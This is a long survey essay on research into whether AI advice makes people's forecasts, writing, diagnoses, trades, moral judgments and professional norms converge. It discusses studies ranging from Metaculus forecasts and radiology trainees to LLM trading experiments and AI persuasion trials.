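Spiro looked for shared errors among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. In the first of three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known, and the correlation between their errors was 0.77. Some of those outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near-certainty.

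The second study covered 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts tend to improve as news comes in, and an accurate model's answer lies in the same direction as the truth. Spiro therefore estimated the two pulls together:

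change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The last term measures the models' own influence. When the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community moved up by an extra 0.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). At the upper end of that interval, the community would have moved toward the models' forecast about as strongly as it moved toward the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence.

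The timing also makes this a weak test. ChatGPT was two months old at the second reading, and the three models whose forecasts Spiro used did not yet exist. Forecasters could have moved towards those models' forecasts only to the extent that the first ChatGPT gave similar answers.

Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead. By a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, the community had an error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The community forecast is a type of median, so a few people copying a chatbot would barely change it. Spiro had only this combined forecast for each question, so the study doesn't show whether individual forecasters had become more alike.

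The third study used 259 questions to compare people's and models' patterns of error across five subjects. On questions that resolved before the launch, people overestimated the chance of a "yes" most in the subjects where the models did (a correlation of 0.87). In technology, both overestimated it by 25 percentage points on average. On questions that resolved after the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28. It should have risen if people were absorbing the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing and could entrench mistakes people already make.

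Five subjects are too few to establish this, though it is plausible. The change in correlation was not significant (p = 0.92), and the later figures for technology and health come from only eight and six questions. The earlier resemblance may also arise partly because people and models were answering mostly the same questions. Spiro gives one average error per subject for the models, apparently covering both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one. If several technology questions unexpectedly resolved as "no", people and models would both seem to have overestimated.

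### Stories, essays and ideas

Experiments on creative work have found clearer signs of convergence. In the best known, published by Doshi and Hauser in 2024, some writers received plot ideas from generative AI and others wrote without them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts that raters found the AI-assisted stories more creative, but that the stories were also significantly more similar to one another.

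Other researchers found similar results with different tasks. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who used a model trained to follow instructions wrote a less varied set of argumentative essays. Anderson and colleagues found that people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but that those ideas overlapped more across the group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that they attributed the overlap to the model suggesting similar ideas to different users.

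The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) estimates the average loss of variety at 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), which is a large effect. The estimate comes from only six results, and the size of the effect varied between studies, but the effect remained when any single study was left out.

The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the same system. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen and Singla, 2026) describes a large crowdsourced study in which people wrote stories or proposed hypotheses. AI help improved the quality of the work and reduced effort, but variety across the group declined as more people used the AI. It declined less when the AI agents differed from one another and when people worked with the AI in smaller steps.

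Varied suggestions may prevent the loss altogether. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment, using 300 plots from a model prompted to take on ten different personas. Writers who drew on these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working without AI, and there was some evidence that writers given a single plot produced more varied ones. The convergence in the original experiment therefore seems to come partly from giving everyone suggestions from the same source in the same way, which is close to what most chatbots do by default.

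Some well-known figures on lost variety compare essays written by AI with essays written by people, so they don't measure what happens when people use AI. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, human-written essays added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4. This comparison leaves out mixed cases, such as a student who asks GPT-4 for an outline and then writes about her own grandmother. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* notes that most earlier studies make only this comparison.

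The way researchers measure similarity adds further doubt. They often convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how close two embeddings are. The result can reflect the texts' length, a problem named in the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026). If AI help changes how much people write, their texts may therefore look more or less alike even if their ideas have not changed. AI may also affect style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which LLM use made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

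Ibrahim and colleagues state that writers' ideas and phrasing remain alike after the writers stop using AI. They cite only a 2024 paper by Ashkinaze and colleagues for this, and one paper is too little to establish a lasting effect.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite several of these experiments as early evidence that AI makes people behave more alike. The experiments show that people take up a model's suggestions and that the overlap is measurable. But a story has no right answer, and similar stories harm no one. Separate evidence is needed on whether the same thing happens when people diagnose a patient or invest their savings.

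### Diagnoses and shared mistakes

The best test of whether AI makes people's errors more alike comes from a teaching hospital in China. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), by He, Li and colleagues, reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees, new to reading scans, who learned to judge whether a growth in the lung was cancerous. The AI, a specialised image-reading system and not an LLM, marked the growth and gave a probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

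In the first experiment, 336 trainees worked in four groups of 84. One group had the AI during a training workshop, one while diagnosing, one at both stages and one at neither. For each mistake a trainee made, the researchers counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the group had made it too. That number falls when people make fewer mistakes, so the table also gives the number expected if each group's mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans (83 multiplied by the group's error rate).

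| When trainees had the AI | Individual accuracy | Others making the same mistake | Expected if spread evenly | Accuracy of three trainees voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 70.5% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 73.3% |
| Diagnosing only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 82.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 88.8% |

Without AI, the trainees' mistakes were heavily concentrated on the same scans. Each mistake was shared by about 1.8 times as many people as it would have been if mistakes were spread evenly across the scans. Among trainees who had the AI only while diagnosing, the ratio was about 1.3. Getting advice from the same system therefore made the 84 people's errors less alike, and groups of three gained more from voting.

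A likely reason is that the AI corrected mistakes most beginners make, while the trainees did not all copy its own mistakes. When its classification was wrong, they rejected it about two-thirds of the time. They could also see the scan throughout, and the top performers won a cash prize. A saver who receives a finished recommendation from a chatbot has less to check it against than the trainees did.

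Trainees who used AI only during training became more accurate individually, but when three of them voted, their accuracy fell 6.4 percentage points short of what three independent judges would achieve, compared with 5.1 points for trainees who never had the AI. Learning from the same annotated examples may have taught the AI-trained group to look for the same things.

In the second experiment, one group of 80 trainees had the AI for 15 scans and then lost it. On the next 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that never had it, and fewer people shared each mistake (an average of 18.4, against 31.9). He and colleagues conclude that the trainees who had used AI kept more varied ways of judging scans. But fewer people seem to have shared each mistake because the group made fewer mistakes overall. Each mistake was shared by about 1.9 times as many people as it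 would have been if the group's mistakes were spread evenly across the scans, compared with 1.8 times in the other group. The trainees kept what they had learned after losing the AI, but their remaining mistakes were no more varied than the other group's.

#### When doctors agree more

Most studies of qualified doctors are small and measure agreement, usually with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement among radiologists looking for fractures in children with brittle bones rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among the five clinicians also rose with AI, from 0.49 to 0.61.

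AI does not always make people decide more alike. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found that agreement rose slightly at every level of experience, but the increases could have been due to chance. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found agreement of 0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it.

Higher agreement could mean that everyone copied the AI. The study of brittle bones provides some evidence against this. On 86 occasions, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right 76 times. But that count leaves out any occasion when most of them accepted a wrong answer from the AI.

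In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists each examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Agreement between them rose from 0.62 without AI to 0.74 with it, and their diagnoses became more accurate. Of 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, they missed the cancer in about 54 without AI and 35 with it.

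The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings, which involved only six slides. Most of these shared errors would probably have happened without AI, because the slides were hard. The pathologist had recognised the cancer when working without AI in only five of the 19 readings. In those five, a colleague using the same tool would have been a poor second opinion. The AI had given all six slides a low confidence score, which the less experienced pathologists did not heed.

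LLMs can also make doctors' decisions more alike in a way a hospital would want, by bringing them closer to an agreed answer. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, radiologists used written reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. Without AI, junior radiologists matched the reference answer 62% of the time and senior ones 77%. With the better of two models, those figures rose to 88% and 92%, and the gap between the groups shrank from 15 percentage points to less than 5.

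### Decisions with no single right answer

Agreement is harder to interpret when doctors choose a treatment, since several choices may be defensible. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to set the radiation dose for the rest of a patient's cancer treatment. Nobody knows what would have happened at a different dose, so there was no correct answer to score against. Nine clinicians chose doses for eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians chose doses for nine liver cancer patients. Each clinician gave a dose, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their dose.

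The clinicians changed about half of their decisions, usually towards the AI's dose. On a scale where 1 would mean that all clinicians chose the same dose for each patient, agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily, and there was no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without seeing the AI. The results therefore suggest that the clinicians' choices became slightly more alike, but most of the disagreement remained. Two of the clinicians judging lung cancer never changed a dose, and one of them pointed out that major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose.

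How much AI could make doctors decide alike depends partly on how uniform its advice is. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models on clinical cases that physicians disagreed strongly about, giving each model every case ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same decision all ten times on at least half of the cases. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of preventive measures varied much less than physicians' ratings. A hospital where every doctor followed such a model would lose most of its disagreement, but Niraula's clinicians were far from doing that.

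An experiment on moral choices suggests that people who go along with AI may also come to agree with it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants conformed about as much to AI answers that came with reasons as to other people's answers. Among those responding to other people, 56% of the answers they gave aloud differed sharply from what they wrote privately, compared with less than 3% among those responding to AI. The experiment measured how far people conformed, so it doesn't show how much their views varied from one another afterwards.

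None of these studies covers court rulings or essay marks. Experiments with planted errors could fill that gap only if they also compared how much decisions vary with and without AI. If judges' sentences varied less with AI, that might mean that judges were treating similar cases alike, or that they had all overlooked the same mitigating fact. If AI brought teachers' marks closer together but no closer to those of a panel working without AI, it would have made marking more consistent but not more accurate.

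### Whether AI traders follow the herd

When investors herd, they ignore their own information and copy other people's trades, which can lead them all to buy or sell at once. In the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs herd.

One study repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino on 32 finance professionals, using four LLMs as the traders in place of the professionals. The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal of the asset's value that is correct 70% of the time. Traders are using their own information if they buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, and herding if they make the same trade as the majority whatever their signal.

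The professionals used their own information in 46% of decisions in one version of the experiment and 51% in another, while the LLMs did so in 61% and 97%. The professionals herded in about 5% and 6% of decisions, and the LLMs never did. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

But ignoring other traders is sometimes a mistake. In a later presentation, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a round in which earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to sell, reasoning that a bad signal made the asset worth 30 on average. Given the earlier trades, the asset was actually worth 83 on average, so buying was the better choice. When given guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A bank that deployed AI traders would presumably give them similar guidance.

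The design also leaves out the main concern about shared AI systems, which is that investors who ask the same chatbot about the same share may receive the same analysis and then all sell without copying one another. In the experiment, each trader received a separate signal, so the traders had different information. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their definition of herding does not cover selling prompted by the same analysis. They also tested AI systems trading by themselves, so the results don't show what human investors do with AI advice.

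In a further variation, the models used their private information in 99% of decisions when green stood for good news and red for bad. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good. Traders relying on models with the same weakness could all make that mistake at once.

Other simulated markets give conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value and ended up with more similar portfolio values than human traders did. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders showed well-known human biases, such as expecting recent price trends to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that different LLMs trade very differently, and suggests that earlier findings of calmer markets may reflect a narrow choice of models.

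Regulators are more worried, but their warnings are forecasts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the committee expects risks from AI to increase, "potentially rapidly", and is asking for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is also running simulations that focus on herding.

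The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, has advised authorities on how to track the use of AI. It recommends watching for firms that rely on the same data or ready-made models, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. But the Board lists market correlations among the hardest risks to monitor, partly because data are scarce. If AI advice were already moving investors in the same direction, regulators might struggle to distinguish that from investors reacting to the same news.

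## How unchecked AI answers could change social and professional norms

A social norm depends on people's beliefs about what others do and what others would disapprove of, and research on AI has rarely measured those beliefs. Even if AI users came to make the same decisions, that would not show that a norm had changed. For example, millions of people might start seeing a doctor after three weeks of coughing because a chatbot told each of them to, without any of them thinking that others do the same or would disapprove of waiting.

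### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists when enough people believe that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and expect enough others to follow it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes two kinds of belief involved. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough people follow the rule. A normative expectation is a belief that enough people think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. Someone with both beliefs prefers to follow the rule, but might stop if either belief changed.

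A widespread habit is therefore not necessarily a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. Conventions, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on, do depend on what others do, but people give up almost nothing by following them. Following a social norm often requires a sacrifice, such as the evening a lawyer may spend reading every case she cites.

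People also differ in how many others must follow a rule before they will, which is why a norm can collapse suddenly. Suppose that 20 of a firm's 100 lawyers read every case they cite whatever their colleagues do, and the other 80 do so only if they think at least 60 of the 100 do. If everyone believes that 70 do, all 100 will read their cases. If a rumour about AI-written briefs lowers that belief to 50, only 20 will. Fewer lawyers will then read their cases because they expected others not to, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether reading cases matters.

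People can also be wrong about what others think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interviews in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. In this way, a norm can survive after most people have privately stopped supporting it.

### How private answers could change beliefs about other people

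A chatbot could affect both empirical and normative expectations without anyone intending it. Its answers often include claims about what is normal, such as "most people wait a few weeks before seeing a doctor". A user who accepts such a claim forms an empirical expectation, whether or not the claim is true. If the answer adds that waiting longer would be irresponsible, the user may form a normative expectation too.

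People who never use AI can pick up the same norms by watching how others behave. If many parents follow similar AI advice about when to keep a feverish child at home, other parents will notice which children are missing from school. They may conclude that good parents keep a child at home in such cases, and later criticise a parent who doesn't.

But private advice is a weak way to coordinate people. Someone who asks a chatbot doesn't know what others asked or were told, whereas someone who hears an announcement over a village loudspeaker knows that the neighbours heard it too. Many people could privately change their minds about a rule and still follow it because each thinks the others support it. Similar AI answers are therefore more likely to change a norm when they lead to visible behaviour or open discussion.

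### Norms about decisions, about other people and about checking

AI advice could affect norms about the decision itself, such as when a parent should take a child to a doctor. Not every decision has a norm, however. If nobody else sees or judges how much a household saves, similar advice could lead households to save similar amounts without creating a norm. A norm about saving would form if, for example, people began to think badly of friends who had no pension.

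AI could also affect the moral norms people use to judge each other. Suppose a man refuses to lend money to a colleague who has never repaid a loan. His friends might think this is mean or sensible, and a friend who asks a chatbot may adopt its answer.

Finally, norms about checking determine what a competent doctor, lawyer, adviser or teacher must verify before acting. Unchecked AI answers threaten these norms most directly, because professionals who see a colleague skip a check have a reason to believe that skipping it is normal.

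Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that norms could change in the long term so that people are expected to have an algorithm validate their personal choices. A patient might then have to explain why she did not ask an AI system before declining a treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues do not measure this effect.

### How AI models judge people who refuse to help

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect AI advice to a moral norm. The paper examines indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and gain or lose reputation by how they treat others. Someone who helps a stranger may get nothing back from that stranger but later receive help from a person who heard about it.

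The researchers gave 21 LLMs 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping another or refusing to. Each description stated whether the model already considered the person in need good or bad. The model had to call the person who helped or refused "good" or "bad". The researchers varied the wording, the kind of help, and the names, which suggested different genders and cultural backgrounds.

A model's rule is a set of four numbers, each giving the probability that the model labels the helper good in one of four situations. The table shows four simple rules from earlier theory. The last column gives the share of encounters in the researchers' simulation in which people helped when everyone used that rule.

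| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person | Encounters with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | About 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | About 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | About 51% |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | About 24% |

Nearly all the models generally called it good to help people who deserved help and bad to refuse them. Most also called it good to help people with bad reputations, but they differed in how they judged a refusal, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule towards people with bad reputations.

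Models from the same company could also differ considerably, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Nearly all the models' verdicts varied somewhat with the gender and apparent background of the people described, and more with the context.

#### What happened in the simulation

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who meet in pairs. In each pair, one person can give up an amount c to give the other a benefit b, which is five times as large in the main simulation. Everyone would gain if everyone helped, but each person keeps c by refusing. Some people always help, some never do, and some help only those with a good reputation.

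Everyone else observes the encounter and updates the helper's reputation using the AI model's rule, with occasional mistakes. People then tend to copy whoever is doing better. The average payoff from a way of behaving is

b × chance of receiving help − c × chance of giving it

and the probability that one person copies another is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the other person's average payoff minus their own. Someone whose payoff is the same gets copied half the time, and someone who is doing much better almost always does. A small amount of random switching keeps any way of behaving from disappearing for good.

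The rules produce different amounts of cooperation because they treat justified refusals differently. Under stern judging, someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation keeps a good reputation, so people can stop helping those who never help. Under image scoring, the same refusal damages the refuser's reputation. Shunning does the most harm because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

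These results apply when everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. When people formed separate opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had performed best of those compared, led to almost no cooperation. If two observers disagree about whether someone deserved help, one will see a refusal as justified and the other as selfish. Rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, were less affected because they ignore the recipient's reputation.

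If everyone consulted the same consistent model about the same events, the similar answers might reduce disagreement about reputations, and some rules would then support more cooperation. But the model could also give everyone a harmful rule. GPT-4o's rule looked close to simple standing, yet it produced little cooperation because it sometimes assigned a good reputation to people who refused to help others in good standing.

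Instructions could change a model's rule, though not always towards the most useful one. Models told to maximise cooperation moved towards image scoring, which did worse in the simulation than stern judging or simple standing when reputations were public.

#### What the simulation assumes

In the simulation, everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict. Pires and colleagues describe this as the simplest case and acknowledge that researchers have barely studied whether people follow AI advice when they judge cooperation. People in the weight-guessing experiment moved less than halfway towards an algorithm's advice. They may be even less willing to change their views of friends than their guesses about strangers' weights.

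In the study, reputations are also either good or bad, and everyone observes every encounter they are not part of. In real life, people can forgive a colleague, ask for his side of the story or decide that a refusal was none of their business. The AI models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results do not describe the systems people use now.

Another limitation is that the simulation compares AI models' rules only with one another and with rules from theory, not with how people currently judge. It therefore cannot show whether adopting a model's rule would make people more or less cooperative. It mainly shows that small differences in moral advice could matter a great deal if people followed it.

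### AI that sets out to persuade

One of the simulation's assumptions is that AI can change people's views, which persuasion experiments have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

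The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. People who accept a chatbot's argument because it makes many factual claims may therefore have little idea whether those claims are true.

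Most of the effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change a norm. Regular conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

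AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, measured partly by petition signing. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

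In these experiments, the researchers told the AI which position to argue for or what action to encourage. A chatbot usually has no such instructions when someone asks it about a cough. The results show how much influence a company or government might have if it used a chatbot to promote a view, but they are weaker evidence about the influence of ordinary advice.

#### Opinionated writing assistants

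People may be less aware of influence when they ask for help with writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. The effect was stronger than when people only read the same suggestions.

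Writing assistants can also change how an author's opinions appear to others, which is closer to the beliefs that support a norm. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote another version of each, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

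About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics rated. The three AI models distorted readers' impressions in largely the same directions, so switching between them would probably not reduce the distortion much.

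If much of what people read about politics has gone through such a system, they might think others' views are firmer and more extreme than those views really are. They could then be mistaken about one another, as the landlords were. But readers judged one writer at a time, and the researchers did not ask them what most people believe or expect. Warning writers about the distortions did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often.

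### AI's favourite words in human speech

Some of the best evidence that AI influences people outside experiments comes from language. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 800,000 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. They looked for words that ChatGPT used much more often than human writers did, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase".

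Researchers estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Several other words that ChatGPT favoured also became more common, and the increase was largest among those it favoured most.

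In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment shows that people pick up an AI system's words, but three minutes is too short to show that the change lasts.

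*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that most AI-associated words had become more common in unscripted speech, but the rise was moderate overall and not statistically significant for "delve". The study did not estimate what would have happened without AI, and according to the paper, these words may already have been spreading before LLMs amplified the trend. Yakura and colleagues' comparison with other words makes AI a more likely cause, though the strength of that evidence depends on how well those words predict what would have happened without AI.

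What happened to "delve" later is more relevant to norms. By the last months of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts had fallen about 15% below the estimate. The fall began around the time OpenAI released a newer model to free users, and as people came to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Speakers may have heard the word less often, or they may have avoided it because they expected listeners to think less of them for using it. If they avoided it, they were responding to a new norm against sounding like AI, which is almost the opposite of adopting its habits.

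### What a study of norm change would measure

None of this evidence shows that a norm has changed. The persuasion experiments measured people's own attitudes and actions, and the language studies measured what people said. Neither shows what people thought others did or expected of them.

Researchers can measure those beliefs. In one experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xiao and Bicchieri gave people the chance to return money to a partner who had sent them some. They asked participants to estimate how much others would return and how much their partner believed they should return. Most participants returned something when both players had started with the same amount, but most returned nothing when the partner had started with twice as much.

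Researchers have also begun to measure norms for AI. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used two games about dividing money. People thought that an LLM acting for someone else should give neither too little nor too much when it made the first move or decided alone. They did not object when an LLM enforced fairness in response to another player's offer. These norms may differ from the ones people apply to each other.

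To study norm change, researchers could ask similar questions before and after months of AI use. For example, they could give an AI system to the lawyers in some randomly chosen offices, and ask the lawyers in all the offices how many of their colleagues read every case they cite and how many would disapprove of someone who didn't. They would also need to check whether changes in these beliefs led to changes in behaviour.

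### When changed behaviour becomes training data

The feedback loop that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe could make AI's influence on people self-reinforcing. If people follow an LLM's advice, their later writing and behaviour will partly reflect it, and future models may learn from records of both.

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain complaint rest at home and 40% see a doctor. A model trained on their accounts always recommends the more common choice, and a third of people follow it while the rest decide as before. The share who rest rises to about 73%. If a second model is trained on the new accounts and a third of people again follow it, the share rises to about 82%, and a third model raises it to about 88%. Resting is then a near-consensus, although nobody has found out whether it is better than seeing a doctor.

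This differs from model collapse, in which models trained on text from other models gradually lose information about the original human data. Developers can reduce that risk by removing AI-generated text, keeping older data or paying people to write new material. These measures would not stop the loop in the example, because people wrote every account and accurately described what they did.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that keeping AI text out of a dataset cannot make the behaviour it records independent of AI. That seems right, but older records would still be useful, because researchers could compare them with newer ones to see how behaviour had changed. Developers could also train models on evidence about which choice leads to better health rather than which choice is more common.

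The example also assumes that people never learn from experience. If resting at home made many of them worse, some would say so, and later models could learn from their complaints. The loop is more dangerous where results are slow or hard to observe, as with pensions, or where no result could settle the question, such as whether a friend behaved badly. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody has yet studied the full loop, from AI advice to changed behaviour and back to a new model.

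### Values that users do not notice

Advice can also depend on unstated values. When a chatbot tells the man with the cough to cancel his holiday and see a doctor, its advice gives a small risk of serious illness more weight than the holiday. He might have weighed them differently, but an answer that reads as medical information gives him no reason to consider this. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people who treat such answers as neutral may adopt values that came from a model's training and its developer's decisions.

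They argue that, across a whole population, this would give a few AI companies a form of influence with no clear precedent. That seems too strong, because governments have long chosen what schoolchildren read, and a few broadcasters once supplied most of a country's news. AI companies are unusual, though, in reaching so many people privately, whereas a broadcaster's critics could watch the same programme as everyone else.

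Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the effect on behaviour to depend on users' access to other expertise, as well as on how concentrated the providers are and how similar their advice is. The effect should be weaker when people can challenge the advice or keep other ways of deciding, so people who cannot afford a professional would be the most affected. Their choices could also be over-represented in later training data, which might make advice given to people with few options look like what most people prefer.

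### What professionals must check

Courts and regulators write down some professional norms, unlike norms about coughs or friendship. These rules mostly keep the professional responsible for the result, but are less definite about how much checking is enough.

#### Lawyers

In US federal courts, Rule 11, which long predates ChatGPT, requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* used this existing rule to punish lawyers who cited invented cases. Judges have continued to fine lawyers for such citations, so the formal standard has not fallen.

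The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI is more flexible. It says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer who has had good experience with a specialised legal tool may need to check less. This is reasonable if the tool is reliable, but it lets the standard of checking decline gradually as lawyers get used to the tool.

Enforcement could also narrow what lawyers are expected to do. Judges mostly punish invented or misquoted cases because these are easy to prove. Lawyers may learn that they must confirm that every case exists. The older expectation that they also read the cases and look for better ones may weaken, because nobody can see when they fail to.

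#### Doctors

Changes in what doctors commonly do can affect what counts as medical negligence. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did, although since a 1997 ruling judges can reject a practice that has no logical basis. If most doctors came to accept AI summaries without opening the patient's record, to save time, a court might eventually treat that as accepted practice that meets the legal standard.

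Professional standards could also shift towards expecting doctors to use AI. Once most doctors consult it, a doctor who does not, or who rejects its advice and turns out to be wrong, may have to explain why. That would encourage doctors to consult AI, but it could also discourage them from overriding it when they have good reason to doubt it.

#### Financial advisers and teachers

In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to use reasonable diligence, care and skill when they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer. A broker who passes on an AI recommendation still has that duty, but people could disagree about how closely the broker must examine the recommendation to meet the "reasonable" standard. The surveys of UK financial firms do not show how closely staff examine AI recommendations.

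Guidance for British schools is unusually specific. In 2025, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, said that AI could not be the only marker of students' coursework. A human must read all of the work and decide its mark, whatever the AI suggested. This keeps the old standard in principle, but a mark sheet looks the same whether a teacher read thirty essays or skimmed them, so teachers have little evidence of whether their colleagues comply.

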